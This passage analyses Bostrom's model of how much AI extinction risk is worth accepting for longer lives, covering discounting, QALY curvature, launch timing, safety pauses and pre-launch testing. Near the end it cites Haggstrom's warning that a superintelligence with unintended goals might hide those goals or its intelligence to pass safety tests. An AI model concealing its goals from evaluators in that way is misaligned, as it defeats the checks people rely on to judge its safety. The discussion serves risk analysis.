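"Slows aging by half" means the death rate rises by about 4.4 percent with each year of age, so it doubles every 16 years. If aging stops, a person keeps the death rate of a 40-year-old, just under 0.2 percent a year.

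A realistic halving of death rates gives a cutoff between 8.5 and 19 percent, depending on whether one uses Jones's 100-year lives or a real 40-year-old's prospects. Even these cutoffs will seem too high to anyone who finds a one-in-ten risk of extinction outrageous. But cutoffs of 30 percent or more require AI to slow aging itself, and Bostrom's 97 percent, which assumes a lifespan of 1,400 years, requires AI to reverse it. Slowing aging has a much larger effect than cures because it delays cancer, heart disease and dementia together, so people saved from one disease do not soon die of another.

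### What the extra years are worth in money

Economists have estimated how much people would pay for these gains. *The Value of Health and Longevity* (Murphy and Topel, 2005) found that reducing cancer mortality by 1 percent would be worth nearly $500 billion to Americans. If the value rose in proportion, a complete cure would be worth about $50 trillion.

Philipson and colleagues value a cure for cancer at $197 trillion. In their main scenario, cancer deaths in the United States fall steadily from 2030, reach zero by 2040 and stay there, which saves 339 million years of life by 2064. They value each year at $580,000, a figure they take from the federal government's assessments of regulations. Jones's model uses $250,000, which would make the same years worth $85 trillion. At $580,000 a year, even a slower, partial cure that reduced cancer deaths by 80 percent over 20 years would be worth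 $134 trillion.

Health systems actually pay much less. Gandjour calculated that new cancer drugs in Germany cost an average of €101,493 for each year of life they add. Even at that price, buying a complete cure in the same small steps would more than triple the country's health spending. Gandjour concludes that current drug prices need to be reconsidered, though the result could also mean that people value their lives at more than their insurers can afford.

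Slowing aging would be worth more than curing any single disease. In *The Economic Value of Targeting Aging*, Scott, Ellison and Sinclair (2021) estimated the value of both longer life and better health from what people would pay for them. For the United States, they valued a slowdown in aging that adds one year to life expectancy at $38 trillion, and one that adds ten years at $367 trillion. They also found that each improvement in how people age makes the next one more valuable, because extra years are worth more to people healthy enough to enjoy them. Some models instead assume that each added year is worth less than the one before.

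At the same price per life-year, the loss from extinction would be far larger than these gains of hundreds of trillions of dollars. About 345 million Americans, with an average of 40 years left, have nearly 14 billion years of life ahead of them. At $580,000 each, those years are worth about $8,000 trillion. The $197 trillion from curing cancer is 2.5 percent of that, and would justify an extinction risk of about 2.4 percent. The price of a life-year cancels out, as in the 40-or-60 example. The result is lower than the 6.4 percent from the German data mainly because the $197 trillion estimate leaves out deaths avoided after 2064 and phases in the cure over ten years.

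### Could AI slow aging?

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, optimistically predicted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that powerful AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. By the end of that period, he wrote, medicine might have eliminated most cancer and doubled the human lifespan to about 150 years. He argued that such an increase would continue an existing trend, since life expectancy almost doubled in the 20th century, from about 40 years to 75.

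That earlier increase came largely from saving children. In 1900, nearly 18 percent of American boys died before their first birthday. By 2005, American men did not reach that cumulative risk of death until age 62, according to a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) summary of *The Value of Health and Longevity* (2005). A child saved from an infection may live another 70 years, but rich countries now have few child deaths left to prevent. To raise life expectancy from 79 to 150 by curing diseases alone, medicine would have to cut the death rate at every age by a factor of about 450.

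Olshansky and colleagues studied death rates from 1990 to 2019 in the United States, Hong Kong and the eight countries with the longest-lived populations (*Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the Twenty-First Century*, 2024). They found that life expectancy rose more slowly after 1990 than before. They expect no more than 15 percent of women and 5 percent of men to live to 100, and consider radical life extension implausible in this century unless medicine can markedly slow aging.

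Amodei expects AI to bring about this exception, so the two forecasts conflict less than they seem to. Olshansky and colleagues have strong evidence that treating diseases one at a time brings smaller and smaller gains, and the Gompertz rule explains why. But their data come from a period when no treatment slowed human aging, so they offer little evidence about whether AI could find one.

There is some early evidence that AI can help find useful drugs. In 2025, Xu and colleagues published a trial in *Nature Medicine* of rentosertib, a drug for a deadly scarring disease of the lungs. The drug's developers used generative AI to find both the molecule and the protein it acts on. After 12 weeks, average lung capacity had risen by 98 milliliters among patients who took 60 milligrams once a day and fallen by 20 milliliters among those on a placebo. The trial, which had only 71 patients, was too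 small and too short to show whether the drug lengthens life.

Better AI may speed up discovery much more than it speeds up trials. To learn whether a drug slows aging, researchers have to wait for people to age, unless regulators accept an earlier sign such as a change in the blood. Bostrom, too, doubts that AI just short of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would quickly reduce death rates. New treatments have to pass lengthy trials and then reach people all over the world. A superintelligence might shorten this process, perhaps by predicting a drug's effects well enough to replace some trials.

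### What would happen without advanced AI

If a cure would have come later without AI, only the years gained by having it sooner count as a benefit of AI. Gandjour estimated that if cancer survival kept improving at the pace of the previous 20 years, a full cure would take about another 44 years. Someone who is 30 today could then have the cure at an age when cancer is most dangerous, even without advanced AI.

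Ordinary life expectancy figures leave out future medical progress because they come from period life tables. CDC (2026), the US public health agency, explains that a period table shows how long people would live if the death rates of a single year never changed, while a cohort table follows people born in one year through their actual lives. An estimate of 40 remaining years based on a period table assumes, in effect, that medicine will not improve.

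How much this matters depends on how fast medicine improves without AI, and recent American experience is discouraging. According to *The US life expectancy rebound*, life expectancy in the United States rose by only 0.1 years between 2010 and 2019, because deaths from heart disease stopped falling as they had before and drug overdoses increased. The record high in 2024 was only 0.2 years above the 2019 level.

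The baseline would matter far more for a treatment that stopped aging. Suppose that AI could provide one now, but that other research would provide it in 20 years. A 40-year-old has about a 9 percent chance of dying before then. Nearly all of the centuries at stake would come after the treatment, so without discounting, the 40-year-old should accept a risk of at most about 9 percent to have it now. An 80-year-old has about a 95 percent chance of dying within 20 years, so the acceptable risk would be close to 95 percent.

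### Other routes to longer life

Critics of Bostrom's calculation argue that people have more options than superintelligence or death from old age. Narrower AI systems, built to design drugs or model cells, might find treatments for aging without the general abilities that make superintelligence dangerous. Ordinary biotechnology might also find them, perhaps more slowly. People who would die before then could turn to cryonics, the preservation of a body or brain at very low temperature in the hope that future medicine can revive it.

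Bostrom does calculate what would happen if death rates fell sharply without superintelligence, and finds that a longer delay would then be best. But this is a separate scenario, to which Bostrom assigns no probability, and the main results leave it out. Including even a modest probability would change the simplest of them considerably. If there were a 30 percent chance that people would reach a life expectancy of 1,400 years by some other route, their expected lifespan without superintelligence would be

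0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 1,400 = 448 years,

and the cutoff would drop from 97 percent to 68 percent. At a 10 percent chance it would be 87 percent. The cutoff stays high unless the other routes are likely to succeed, so critics need to show more than that they are possible.

Unlike the other routes, cryonics would not have to cure anything now. If it had a 20 percent chance of working, it would remove a fifth of the loss from dying before a cure arrived. In the 20-year example, the acceptable risk would fall from 9 percent to about 7 percent for the 40-year-old, and from 95 percent to 76 percent for the 80-year-old. If cryonics failed, it would harm only people who were already legally dead, while a failed superintelligence would kill everyone, including those who never wanted to take the risk.

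Bostrom agrees that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer for superintelligence, but doubts that either will help enough people soon. He thinks there is a fair chance that existing cryonics methods already preserve people well enough, and have for decades, yet almost nobody signs up. Many people are put off by the idea of waking up cut off from the life they knew. Longevity medicine would be more popular, but progress has been slow, and expensive treatments might not reach most of the world. Bostrom adds that civilization could collapse or destroy itself in some other way while people waited.

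The low uptake of cryonics is weaker evidence than it seems, because it reflects today's prices and social attitudes. A government seriously considering a 10 percent risk of human extinction to save its older citizens could first offer them free preservation and spend heavily on aging research. Bostrom's point about the slow progress of longevity medicine is harder to answer, since no treatment yet slows human aging and nobody knows how long it would take to find one. AI that falls short of superintelligence might speed up that search. Bostrom sees this as a reason to start any pause in AI development as late as possible, when medical researchers would already have the most capable of the safer systems.

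## Bostrom's test: does life expectancy rise?

Jones's model includes both longer life and greater wealth. Bostrom starts with a simpler model that ignores wealth and compares life expectancy if society launches superintelligence now with life expectancy if it never does. A launch has a probability x of killing everyone immediately.

Without superintelligence, people in the model have an average of 40 years left. Bostrom gets this figure by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from global life expectancy at birth, about 73, and rounding. With superintelligence, he assumes that rejuvenation treatments would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year, and keep it there. Life expectancy would then be 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. Launching raises life expectancy if

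(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

Bostrom considers 1,400 years conservative, because most deaths among 20-year-olds come from accidents and other external causes, which superintelligence might also prevent. The exact number hardly matters, since half as many years would still give a cutoff of 94 percent.

The general version of the test allows for changes in the quality of life. Launching raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if

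x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀),

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly mortality rates without superintelligence and with it, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life in each case. If superintelligence added only 20 years and did not improve the quality of life, the cutoff would be 33 percent, as in the 40-or-60 example.

The formula assigns failure a value of zero, since everyone dies. Some critics object that a badly designed superintelligence might keep people alive in misery. If failure meant 1,400 years of life, each as bad as a year after success would be good, the cutoff would fall from 97 percent to 49 percent. But Bostrom notes that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might leave some people alive and unharmed, in which case the acceptable probability of building one would be higher than the acceptable probability of extinction.

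### Higher life expectancy and acceptable risk

Bostrom's simple model shows only when a launch would raise the life expectancy of people now alive. He does not argue that society should accept a 97 percent risk of extinction, and he writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Readers can easily miss this limit because he titles his tables of cutoffs "Acceptable AI-risk". He has since warned that reading the model that way could be highly misleading, since it ignores how gains and losses are distributed and whether extra years lose value.

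Average life expectancy can rise even if almost everyone dies sooner. In this model, as in Jones's, x can also stand for the share of the population that a launch would kill. A technology that was certain to kill 96 percent of people and give the rest 1,400 years each would pass the test, because the average would rise from 40 years to 56. Hardly anyone would find that acceptable. Bostrom replies to this kind of objection that deliberately killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the consequences are the same. He may be right, but if so, life expectancy alone can't determine whether a risk is acceptable.

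### Surgery or Russian roulette

Several writers, including Tam Hunt and Roman Yampolskiy, have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to risky surgery. He describes a patient with advanced heart disease who can expect to live several more months without an operation. Bypass surgery might kill the patient on the operating table, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many years in better health.

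Someone who declines to play Russian roulette goes home safely, while a patient who declines the surgery soon dies of the disease. Bostrom argues that humanity is in the patient's position, because disease, aging and other causes kill about 170,000 people every day, or 62 million a year. People also face wars, engineered diseases and other dangers that superintelligence might help prevent.

Bostrom is right that doing nothing is not safe for people alive today. But the patient has only months to live, while the average person has decades. Suppose the patient has six months left and successful surgery would extend that to ten years. The patient's cutoff is 95 percent, close to humanity's 97. If both discount the future at 3 percent a year, the patient's cutoff falls only to 94 percent, while humanity's falls to 44 percent. This is because the patient would enjoy most of the benefit within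 a few years, but most of humanity's 1,400 years lie centuries away. A patient who dies in surgery also leaves the rest of humanity alive, and has normally consented to the operation.

Real patients do not always choose the treatment with the highest life expectancy. McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1978) interviewed people with operable lung cancer. Surgery offered them a better chance of surviving five years than radiation therapy, and possibly a longer life expectancy, but it carried a risk of immediate death, which they strongly disliked. When the researchers combined the patients' attitudes with survival data, radiation therapy appeared the better choice for several of them.

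The way doctors describe the options also affects what people choose. McNeil, Pauker and Sox (1982) found that surgery appealed to people much more when they saw life expectancies than when they saw the cumulative chances of surviving or dying. Bostrom's test uses life expectancy, so it presents the gamble in the form that made surgery more attractive in that experiment.

### What discounting does to the 97 percent

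The 97 percent cutoff assumes that a year of life in the distant future counts as much as a year now. Bostrom discounts future years only later in his paper, when he considers the timing of a launch. The cutoffs below are not in the paper, but they follow from its mortality rates, its three discount rates and its medium value (0.26) for the curvature of utility over years of life. The last column also assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good.

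| Discount rate | All years count equally, apart from discounting | With curvature of 0.26 | With curvature and doubled quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | 93% | 96% |
| 1.5% | 61% | 50% | 70% |
| 3% | 44% | 35% | 61% |
| 5% | 32% | 25% | 55% |

At a discount rate of 3 percent, the 40 years are again worth 18.2 present years, and the 1,400 years are worth 32.6. The cutoff is 1 − 18.2/32.6, or 44 percent. Living forever would be worth 33.3 present years and would raise the cutoff only to 45 percent. Critics are right that the figure of 1,400 years is arbitrary, but the choice makes little difference at any ordinary discount rate.

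Many people give their own distant future less weight, though it is less clear that they should. Someone who considers this mere impatience would use a discount rate of zero and get a cutoff above 90 percent, with or without the curvature.

The model's constant death rate also affects the discounted results. A rate of 1/40, or 2.5 percent a year, would mean about 560,000 deaths a day worldwide, more than three times the actual number. The model has the right average lifespan, but too many people die early and too many live far beyond 80. This spread makes no difference without discounting, because only the average counts, but with discounting it makes life without superintelligence look less valuable than it is. For a person certain to live exactly 40 more years, those years are worth 23.3 present years at a 3 percent rate, and the cutoff is 28 percent instead of 44. The cutoff for a real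 population, with its mixture of ages, would be in between.

Better quality of life has the opposite effect, because it would begin right after a successful launch. If life became twice as good and the curvature were zero, no discount rate could lower the cutoff below 50 percent. But doubling is a strong assumption. On the usual QALY scale, a year in full health counts as 1, so only people whose present health scores 0.5 or less could double their quality of life by becoming healthy. For everyone else, life would have to become better than healthy life is now.

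### Do extra years lose value?

Bostrom also makes each extra year add less value than the one before, as in the square-root example, by raising the number of discounted, quality-adjusted years to a power below 1. With his medium curvature of 0.26, the power is 0.74, so doubling that number makes a life 67 percent more valuable instead of 100 percent. This curvature applies to years of life, so it is not comparable with the γ of 2 or 3 that Jones applies to consumption.

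The medium value matches an experiment by Bleichrodt and Pinto, in *The Validity of QALYs Under Non-Expected Utility*. They interviewed 51 economics students in Barcelona, who imagined that they had either disease A or disease B, with even odds. Each student chose a treatment before finding out which disease it was. One treatment gave 55 years of good health if the disease was A, but none if it was B. The other gave 45 years for A and some years for B.

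The researchers asked how many years for B would make the two treatments equally attractive. They then improved the first treatment so that it also gave that many years for B, and asked again how many years the second treatment would have to give. Over six rounds, the median answers were 2.3, 5.1, 8.2, 12.3, 17.3 and 22.6 years. Each increase made up for the same loss of ten years for disease A, so each was worth the same to the student. But the increases grew from 2.3 years to 5.3, so each added year was worth less than the one before. A power of 0.74 fitted the answers on average, though about a quarter of the students valued all years equally.

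These answers cover roughly the first 23 years of remaining life. Using them to value 1,400 years is a very large extrapolation, and the result depends on the kind of curve used. Bleichrodt and Pinto found that a curve with a constant discount rate fitted the answers about as well as the power curve did, so we can't use the answers to determine which is right. Their estimates imply a discount rate of roughly 4.6 percent a year. If the students were discounting at that rate, Bostrom's cutoff would be about 34 percent. If they were not discounting at all and their answers followed the power curve, it would be 93 percent.

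Bleichrodt and Pinto say that people may value later years less because they already have many years, or because the later ones are further away. Combining a 3 percent discount rate with a curvature of 0.26, which gives the 35 percent cutoff, may therefore count the same impatience twice.

Larger studies favor the power curve and find stronger curvature. In *A Test of the Predictive Validity of Non-linear QALY Models*, Abellán Perpiñán, Pinto Prades and colleagues surveyed nearly 1,300 members of the Spanish public. One group judged 43 states of health, each lasting ten years. The researchers used these answers to predict how a second group would judge lives that combined the same states with periods of full health. A power curve predicted the second group's answers clearly better than a constant discount rate did, and the best power was 0.65. Bostrom takes his high curvature, 0.35, from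 this result. It gives a cutoff of 90 percent without discounting and 32 percent with a 3 percent discount rate.

In *Quality-Adjusted Life-Years without Constant Proportionality*, Craig, Rand and colleagues asked 5,367 people to choose between longer lives with health problems and shorter lives without them. They found a power of only 0.415 overall, which would lower the cutoff at a 3 percent discount rate to 21 percent. But the power was 0.403 when the questions gave lifespans in days and 0.654 when they used years. Changing the unit would not affect a true power curve, so people may be responding to the wording, or the curve may flatten differently over long periods than over short ones. For lives measured in decades or centuries, 0.654 is the more relevant figure, and it is close to the Spanish result.

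These curvatures matter much less than the discount rate. Even with a power of 0.415, the undiscounted cutoff is still 77 percent, because 1,400 years is 35 times as long as 40 years.

### Why people refuse the coin flip

Bostrom illustrates diminishing value with a coin flip. Heads doubles a person's remaining lifespan, and tails kills the person immediately. If all years count equally, the gamble breaks even, and a small bonus should make it attractive. Bostrom expects that few people would accept it, even with an extra $10,000 or an extra year of life for heads.

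A curvature of 0.26 explains this refusal. A person with 40 years left would need about 102 years, not 80, to accept even odds of death. But the same curvature implies that the person would accept up to a 40 percent chance of immediate death to double those 40 years, which many people would surely also refuse. Discounting explains more of their reluctance. At a 3 percent discount rate, the 40 years a person already has are worth 23 present years, while the next 40 are worth only 7. The highest acceptable risk is then 23 percent.

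Some direct evidence comes from Stiggelbout, Kiebert and colleagues (1994), who studied 30 men who had recovered from testicular cancer. Most were averse to gambling with years of life. According to Bleichrodt and Pinto, the median patient was indifferent between four certain years in good health and an even chance of ten years or death. Someone maximizing life expectancy would have wanted five certain years to give up the gamble. This implies a power of about 0.76 for the median patient, close to Bostrom's medium value.

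The refusal may also have little to do with the value of extra years. Bleichrodt and Pinto point out that the median patient's answer fits a person who values all years equally but treats a 50 percent chance of success as if it were 40 percent. *Prospect theory in the health domain* (2013) measured this kind of pessimism about probabilities separately from the value of life-years. It found that people valued gained years almost equally, and that pessimism could explain their caution about gains. People also gave extra weight to losses.

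If pessimism about probabilities is a mistake, a careful calculation should correct for it rather than let it lower the cutoff. But Bleichrodt and Pinto designed their questions so that such pessimism would not affect the results, and most students still valued later years less. So some of the curvature is probably real, though perhaps less than people's reactions to the coin flip suggest.

The mathematician Olle Haggstrom predicts in *Full speed ahead!* that the average person, if asked, would not accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. This is a guess, not a survey result, but if he is right, none of the measured curvatures can account for such caution. People may be thinking of their children or of humanity's future, which a calculation of their own remaining years leaves out.

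### Is a life full at seventy?

Some people believe a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from living longer. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view. He distinguishes it from the "fair innings" view in medical ethics, which holds that everyone deserves a chance at a normal lifespan. If people normally lived to 500, a fair innings would presumably grow to 500 years, but on the full cup view the years after 70 would still add little.

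The strict version of this view would eliminate most of the benefit in Bostrom's model. A 30-year-old who was sure to reach 70 anyway would have reason to accept risk only for a better life before 70, not for a longer one. If superintelligence doubled the quality of those 40 years, the cutoff would be 50 percent.

A milder version makes less difference, unless people also discount the future. If each year after 70 counted a tenth as much as an earlier year, the 30-year-old's cutoff for longer life alone would still be 77 percent, because there would be so many of those years. Adding a 3 percent discount rate would lower the cutoff to about 3 percent, because the extra years are also at least 40 years away.

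Bostrom thinks the view confuses age with the conditions that usually come with it. Old people today often suffer from several illnesses, pain, loneliness and the loss of their independence, so it isn't surprising that many people don't want to live much past 70. A successful superintelligence might restore their health and youth, and their friends and families could live on with them. He sees no reason why another year under those conditions should lose its value just because a person was born more than 70 years ago.

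He adds that many old people value their remaining time highly even now. In a study by Joel Tsevat and colleagues of hospital patients aged 80 or older, more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. People who made decisions for the patients underestimated how much the patients wanted to keep that time. Patients still alive a year later were even less willing to give up time.

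This is good evidence against the claim that life after 70 has little value. It is weaker evidence about very long lives, because the patients were judging a single year. A person could deny that life is complete by 70 and still doubt that a tenth century would be worth as much as the first.

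## When to launch: deaths during delay against safety progress

All the cutoffs so far compare using a technology now with never using it, but people can also wait if further work can lower the risk. Suppose that a launch today has a 10 percent risk of killing everyone, and a launch next year would have a 5 percent risk. With Bostrom's lifespans of 40 and 1,400 years, launching today gives people 1,260 expected years. Launching next year gives them about 1,298, even though one person in 40 dies in the meantime. The 10 percent risk is far below the 97 percent cutoff, but launching today would still give people an average of 38 fewer years than waiting.

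Launching at a risk below the cutoff is therefore better than never launching, but it may be worse than launching later. In timing models, the best launch date is when the benefit of further safety work no longer makes up for the harm from waiting.

### Binder's rule

Bostrom cites an earlier, minimal timing model by Damon Binder (2021), in which the only goal is for humanity to survive until it has a safe superintelligence. Waiting makes a launch more likely to succeed, but it exposes humanity to a background hazard, the yearly chance of extinction from other causes such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. The best time to launch is when the yearly percentage growth in the chance of success equals the background hazard.

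For example, if a launch has an 80 percent chance of success and another year of work would raise that to 84 percent, the chance of success grows by 5 percent in relative terms. Waiting is worthwhile unless humanity's chance of dying out from other causes during that year is about 5 percent or more.

If the risk of a launch falls at a steady rate r and the background hazard is h, the rule is to launch once the risk has fallen to h/(h + r). If the launch risk falls by 10 percent a year, humanity should wait until it is about 1 percent when the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year, or about 9 percent when the hazard is 1 percent a year.

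### Bostrom's rule

Bostrom applies similar reasoning to the lives of people now alive, so the main danger of waiting is ordinary death. If a launch today would have a risk of p₀, he assumes that a launch after t years would have a risk of

p(t) = p₀ × e^(−rt).

Safety progress of 10 percent a year gives an r of about 0.105. As before, the yearly death rate is 2.5 percent before launch (m₀) and about 0.07 percent after a successful launch (m₁).

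Waiting another year has two benefits. People live that year before taking the risk, and the risk falls by about r × p, which is worth 1,400 × r × p expected years. The cost is that a share m₀ of people die before the launch, and each of them loses a 1 − p chance of 1,400 years. The benefits equal the cost when

1 + 1,400 × r × p = 1,400 × m₀ × (1 − p).

Since 1,400 is 1/m₁, this simplifies to

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

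Society should launch as soon as the risk is at or below the threshold p*, which is about 19 percent with 10 percent yearly safety progress. Waiting another year gains about 75 expected years and loses 17.5 when the risk is 50 percent, but gains only 16 and loses 31.5 when the risk is 10 percent.

The best wait is ln(p₀/p*)/r years. The formulas give these results:

| Safety progress per year | Launch once risk is at most | Wait if risk is now 20% | Wait if risk is now 50% | Wait if risk is now 95% |
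|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

Without safety progress, the threshold is the 97 percent cutoff from the now-or-never model, since waiting would achieve nothing. For a 95 percent risk and 1 percent progress, the wait is 31.4 years. A reader who reran the model found that Bostrom's table misprints this as 14.3.

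Both very slow and very fast safety progress favor an early launch. If progress is very slow, people die during the wait and the risk hardly changes. If it is very fast, a year or two is enough to remove most of the danger. For an initial 50 percent risk of killing everyone, the longest optimal wait is 9.6 years, which occurs when the risk falls by about 8 percent a year. If the risk falls by less than 2.3 percent a year, the best choice is to launch immediately.

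Bostrom's threshold is almost the same formula as Binder's because m₁ is tiny. The results differ greatly because Bostrom uses a person's yearly chance of dying as the hazard, while Binder uses humanity's yearly chance of extinction, which is far lower. With 10 percent safety progress, Bostrom's rule allows a 19 percent risk, where Binder's might allow 1 percent.

### How much the launch date matters

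Waiting nine years when the initial risk is 50 percent raises life expectancy from 700 years to about 910. But when the initial risk is 20 percent, the best wait is eight months, and it adds less than one year to a life expectancy of 1,120. Launching somewhat later than the best date also lowers life expectancy only slightly, so even a modest concern for anything besides one's own lifespan can change the best date by a decade. In a comment on Bostrom's paper, a reader calculated that giving up 10 percent of life expectancy for the sake of future generations would move the launch from eight months away to 11 years away, reducing the risk from 19 percent to about 6 percent.

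The date also depends heavily on the model's death rate of 2.5 percent, which is more than three times the actual rate. About 62 million of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people die each year, or 0.75 percent. The higher rate exaggerates the loss from waiting in the timing model, where everyone alive at a successful launch gets the same 1,400 years, whatever their age, so the loss depends on how many people die before then. With the actual rate and 10 percent progress, the threshold drops from 19 percent to 6 percent, and the wait for an initial risk of 20 percent increases from eight months to about 11 years. People now alive would die at a higher rate as they aged, so the best wait would be somewhat shorter, but still years.

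Bostrom's rate would be realistic for the next few years only if people also faced about a 1.75 percent chance each year of dying in wars or other disasters that superintelligence would prevent.

### Discounting and a better life

Discounting at a rate ρ (rho) changes the threshold to

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + ρ + r).

Discounting lowers the threshold, as it lowered the cutoff in the now-or-never model. At a discount rate of 3 percent and 10 percent yearly progress, the wait for a 20 percent risk rises from eight months to 2.6 years, and the wait for a 50 percent risk rises from 9.4 to 11.3 years.

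Discounting matters most when progress is slow. With 1 percent progress and an initial risk of 50 percent, discounting changes the best choice from launching immediately to waiting 29 years. With no progress, society should never launch, because 50 percent is above the 44 percent cutoff at that discount rate.

If life after the launch would also be much better, discounting has the opposite effect. The thresholds below are for 10 percent yearly progress.

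| Discount rate | Threshold if life is equally good | Threshold if life is twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.6% | 18.9% |
| 1.5% | 16.7% | 22.1% |
| 3% | 15.1% | 24.7% |
| 5% | 13.5% | 27.5% |

Impatient people care less about distant centuries, but they also want a better life to start soon. When life would be twice as good, their desire to start early has the larger effect.

While safety is improving, the prospect of a better life can justify only a limited risk, however good that life might be. At a 3 percent discount rate and 10 percent safety progress, the risk threshold for launching never rises above 34 percent. A more valuable future increases the loss from dying before the launch, but it also increases the loss from a failed launch that more safety work could have prevented.

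Bostrom's medium curvature for years of life, 0.26, delays the launch somewhat. With a 3 percent discount rate and doubled quality of life, the wait increases from 6.7 years to 8.4 for a 50 percent risk, and from zero to 1.1 years for a 20 percent risk.

### A burst of progress once the system exists

So far the model assumes that superintelligence is ready to launch and that safety improves at a constant rate. Bostrom's more detailed version splits the time before launch into the years until someone can build the system and a deliberate pause between building and deploying it.

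Before the system exists, safety researchers have to work with weaker systems and with theory. Once it exists, they can test it under controlled conditions, look for ways it might fail, and use its abilities to help with their research. Bostrom therefore expects a burst of progress, which slows as researchers solve the easier problems. One of his scenarios, in which the system is available now, has these stages:

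| Stage of the pause | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Risk at the end, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial burst | 0.3 years | 70% | 35% |
| Fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 26% |
| Slower progress | 5 years | 5% | 20% |
| Very slow progress | Indefinite | 2% | Falls gradually |

With a 3 percent discount rate and the medium curvature, the best pause is 3.6 months for an initial risk of 5 percent, 1.3 years for 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years for 80 percent or more. Each pause ends exactly when a stage ends, because the slower progress of the next stage isn't worth the wait. Their lengths mostly reflect Bostrom's guesses about how long each stage would last. If the burst lasted three years instead of four months, the best pause would lengthen to about two and a half years for an initial risk of 50 percent, but shorten to about three years for 80 percent, because the risk would drop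 much faster.

Pauses end this way because, under the simple rule, the safer a system becomes, the faster its risk must fall to justify further delay. Without discounting, waiting at a risk of 50 percent is worthwhile if the risk falls by at least 2.3 percent a year. At a risk of 20 percent, it has to fall by at least 9 percent a year, and at 5 percent, by at least 37 percent.

Bostrom also calculates the best plan if society could speed up development, and summarizes it as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The calculation assumes that the system would normally be ten years away and that safety improves by 5 percent a year until the system exists. For an initial risk of 20 or 50 percent, the best plan is to build the system immediately, pause for 1.3 years and then launch, 8.7 years earlier than otherwise possible.

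The case for hurrying depends on the burst of safety progress expected once the system exists. If safety improved at the same rate before and after that point, only the total time until launch would matter. When that time was long enough to require a pause, each year saved in development would add a year to the pause. Bostrom also assumes that faster development loses only the safety progress that would have been made in the years saved. The burst might be smaller if a rush led developers to choose a more dangerous design or left too few researchers ready to study the system.

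Researchers plausibly learn more from the real system than from weaker ones, but the figures of 70 and 25 percent a year are assumptions. Developers could also use the system to help build more powerful ones, and the risk could rise during the pause if capabilities improved faster than safety. Houlden notes that a pause alone is unlikely to make AI safer and should come with investment in safety research.

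### If death rates change before the launch

If people lived longer without superintelligence, fewer would die during a delay, which would justify a longer pause before launch. If death rates fell to Bostrom's post-launch level as soon as the system existed, the best pause would rise from 1.3 to 6.3 years for an initial risk of 50 percent, and from 6.3 to about 25 years for an initial risk of 95 percent. With a discount rate of 1.5 percent instead of 3 percent, these longer pauses would become about 15 and 41 years.

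Bostrom estimates that if people became confident that medicine would slow age-related decline by 90 percent within five years, waiting 50 years for superintelligence would lead to no more deaths than waiting less than ten years does now.

Even if nobody died, launching eventually could be best, because people might want the better life that superintelligence could bring. But if a launch offered neither a longer life nor a better one, the acceptable risk of catastrophe would be zero.

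Bostrom thinks that if death rates changed suddenly around that time, they would more likely rise than fall. AI systems just short of superintelligence could help people make biological weapons, run swarms of armed drones or start a major war, while new medicines would take years to reach most patients. If the death rate doubled, the best pause for a 20 percent risk would drop from 1.3 years to 6.6 months, but for a 50 percent risk it would stay at 1.3 years.

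### Testing before launch

Nobody would know the exact risk of a launch, so Bostrom's last model starts with seven equally likely values for it, from 1 percent to 99 percent, that average 50 percent. Each time safety work has reduced the risk by another fifth, researchers run a test. The system's chance of failing the test equals its current risk.

The first test comes after about two months, when the average risk has fallen to 40 percent. Passing lowers the average to 24 percent, because safer systems are more likely to pass, and failing raises it to 64 percent. Unlike a fixed launch date, testing lets society launch early after several passes and wait longer after failures.

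If the system is available now, tests increase the average wait from 3.9 years to about 5 and reduce the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. If safety improves by 10 percent a year instead of 5 percent in the five-year stage, tests shorten the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly raise the average risk. Across Bostrom's eight scenarios, tests raise expected utility by 0.06 to 3.6 percent. He says the gains are small partly because he assumes the tests are infrequent and not very sensitive.

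The model assumes that dangerous systems fail tests more often than safe ones. Haggstrom warns that a superintelligence with goals its makers did not intend might hide those goals or its intelligence. If the most dangerous systems were also the best at passing tests, a pass would be much weaker evidence of safety, and launching early after several passes could be a serious mistake.

Tests also help only if a bad result would change the decision. Bostrom stresses that decision-makers have to be willing and able to act on what they learn.

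### Uneven progress and irreversible harm

Safety research might produce little for years before a breakthrough, or researchers might have to solve several separate problems before the risk falls much. A rule based only on the next year of waiting can then give the wrong answer. Suppose the risk is 50 percent, does not change for five years, and then falls by 30 percent a year. Launching after ten years would give people more than 1,000 expected years of life, compared with 700 if the launch were immediate. The rule would still favor launching immediately, because people would die during the next year of waiting and the risk would not fall.

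A similar problem affected Houlden's results, which came from adding pauses to Jones's growth-only model. In this version, AI raises yearly growth from 2 percent to 30 percent and carries a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction. A pause does harm by delaying wealth, not by allowing deaths from disease.

Houlden first considered a six-month pause that would lower the yearly risk from 1 percent to either 0.95 or 0.9 percent. The pause helped only when the curvature of utility was low and either the discount rate was low or the pause cut the risk to 0.9 percent. In the best case, the pause increased the value of the future by 3.27 percent, while in other cases it reduced that value by around 0.4 percent. Curvature matters because people with low curvature would run the AI for decades, so they would benefit from a lower yearly risk for much longer than people with high curvature, who would soon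 turn it off.

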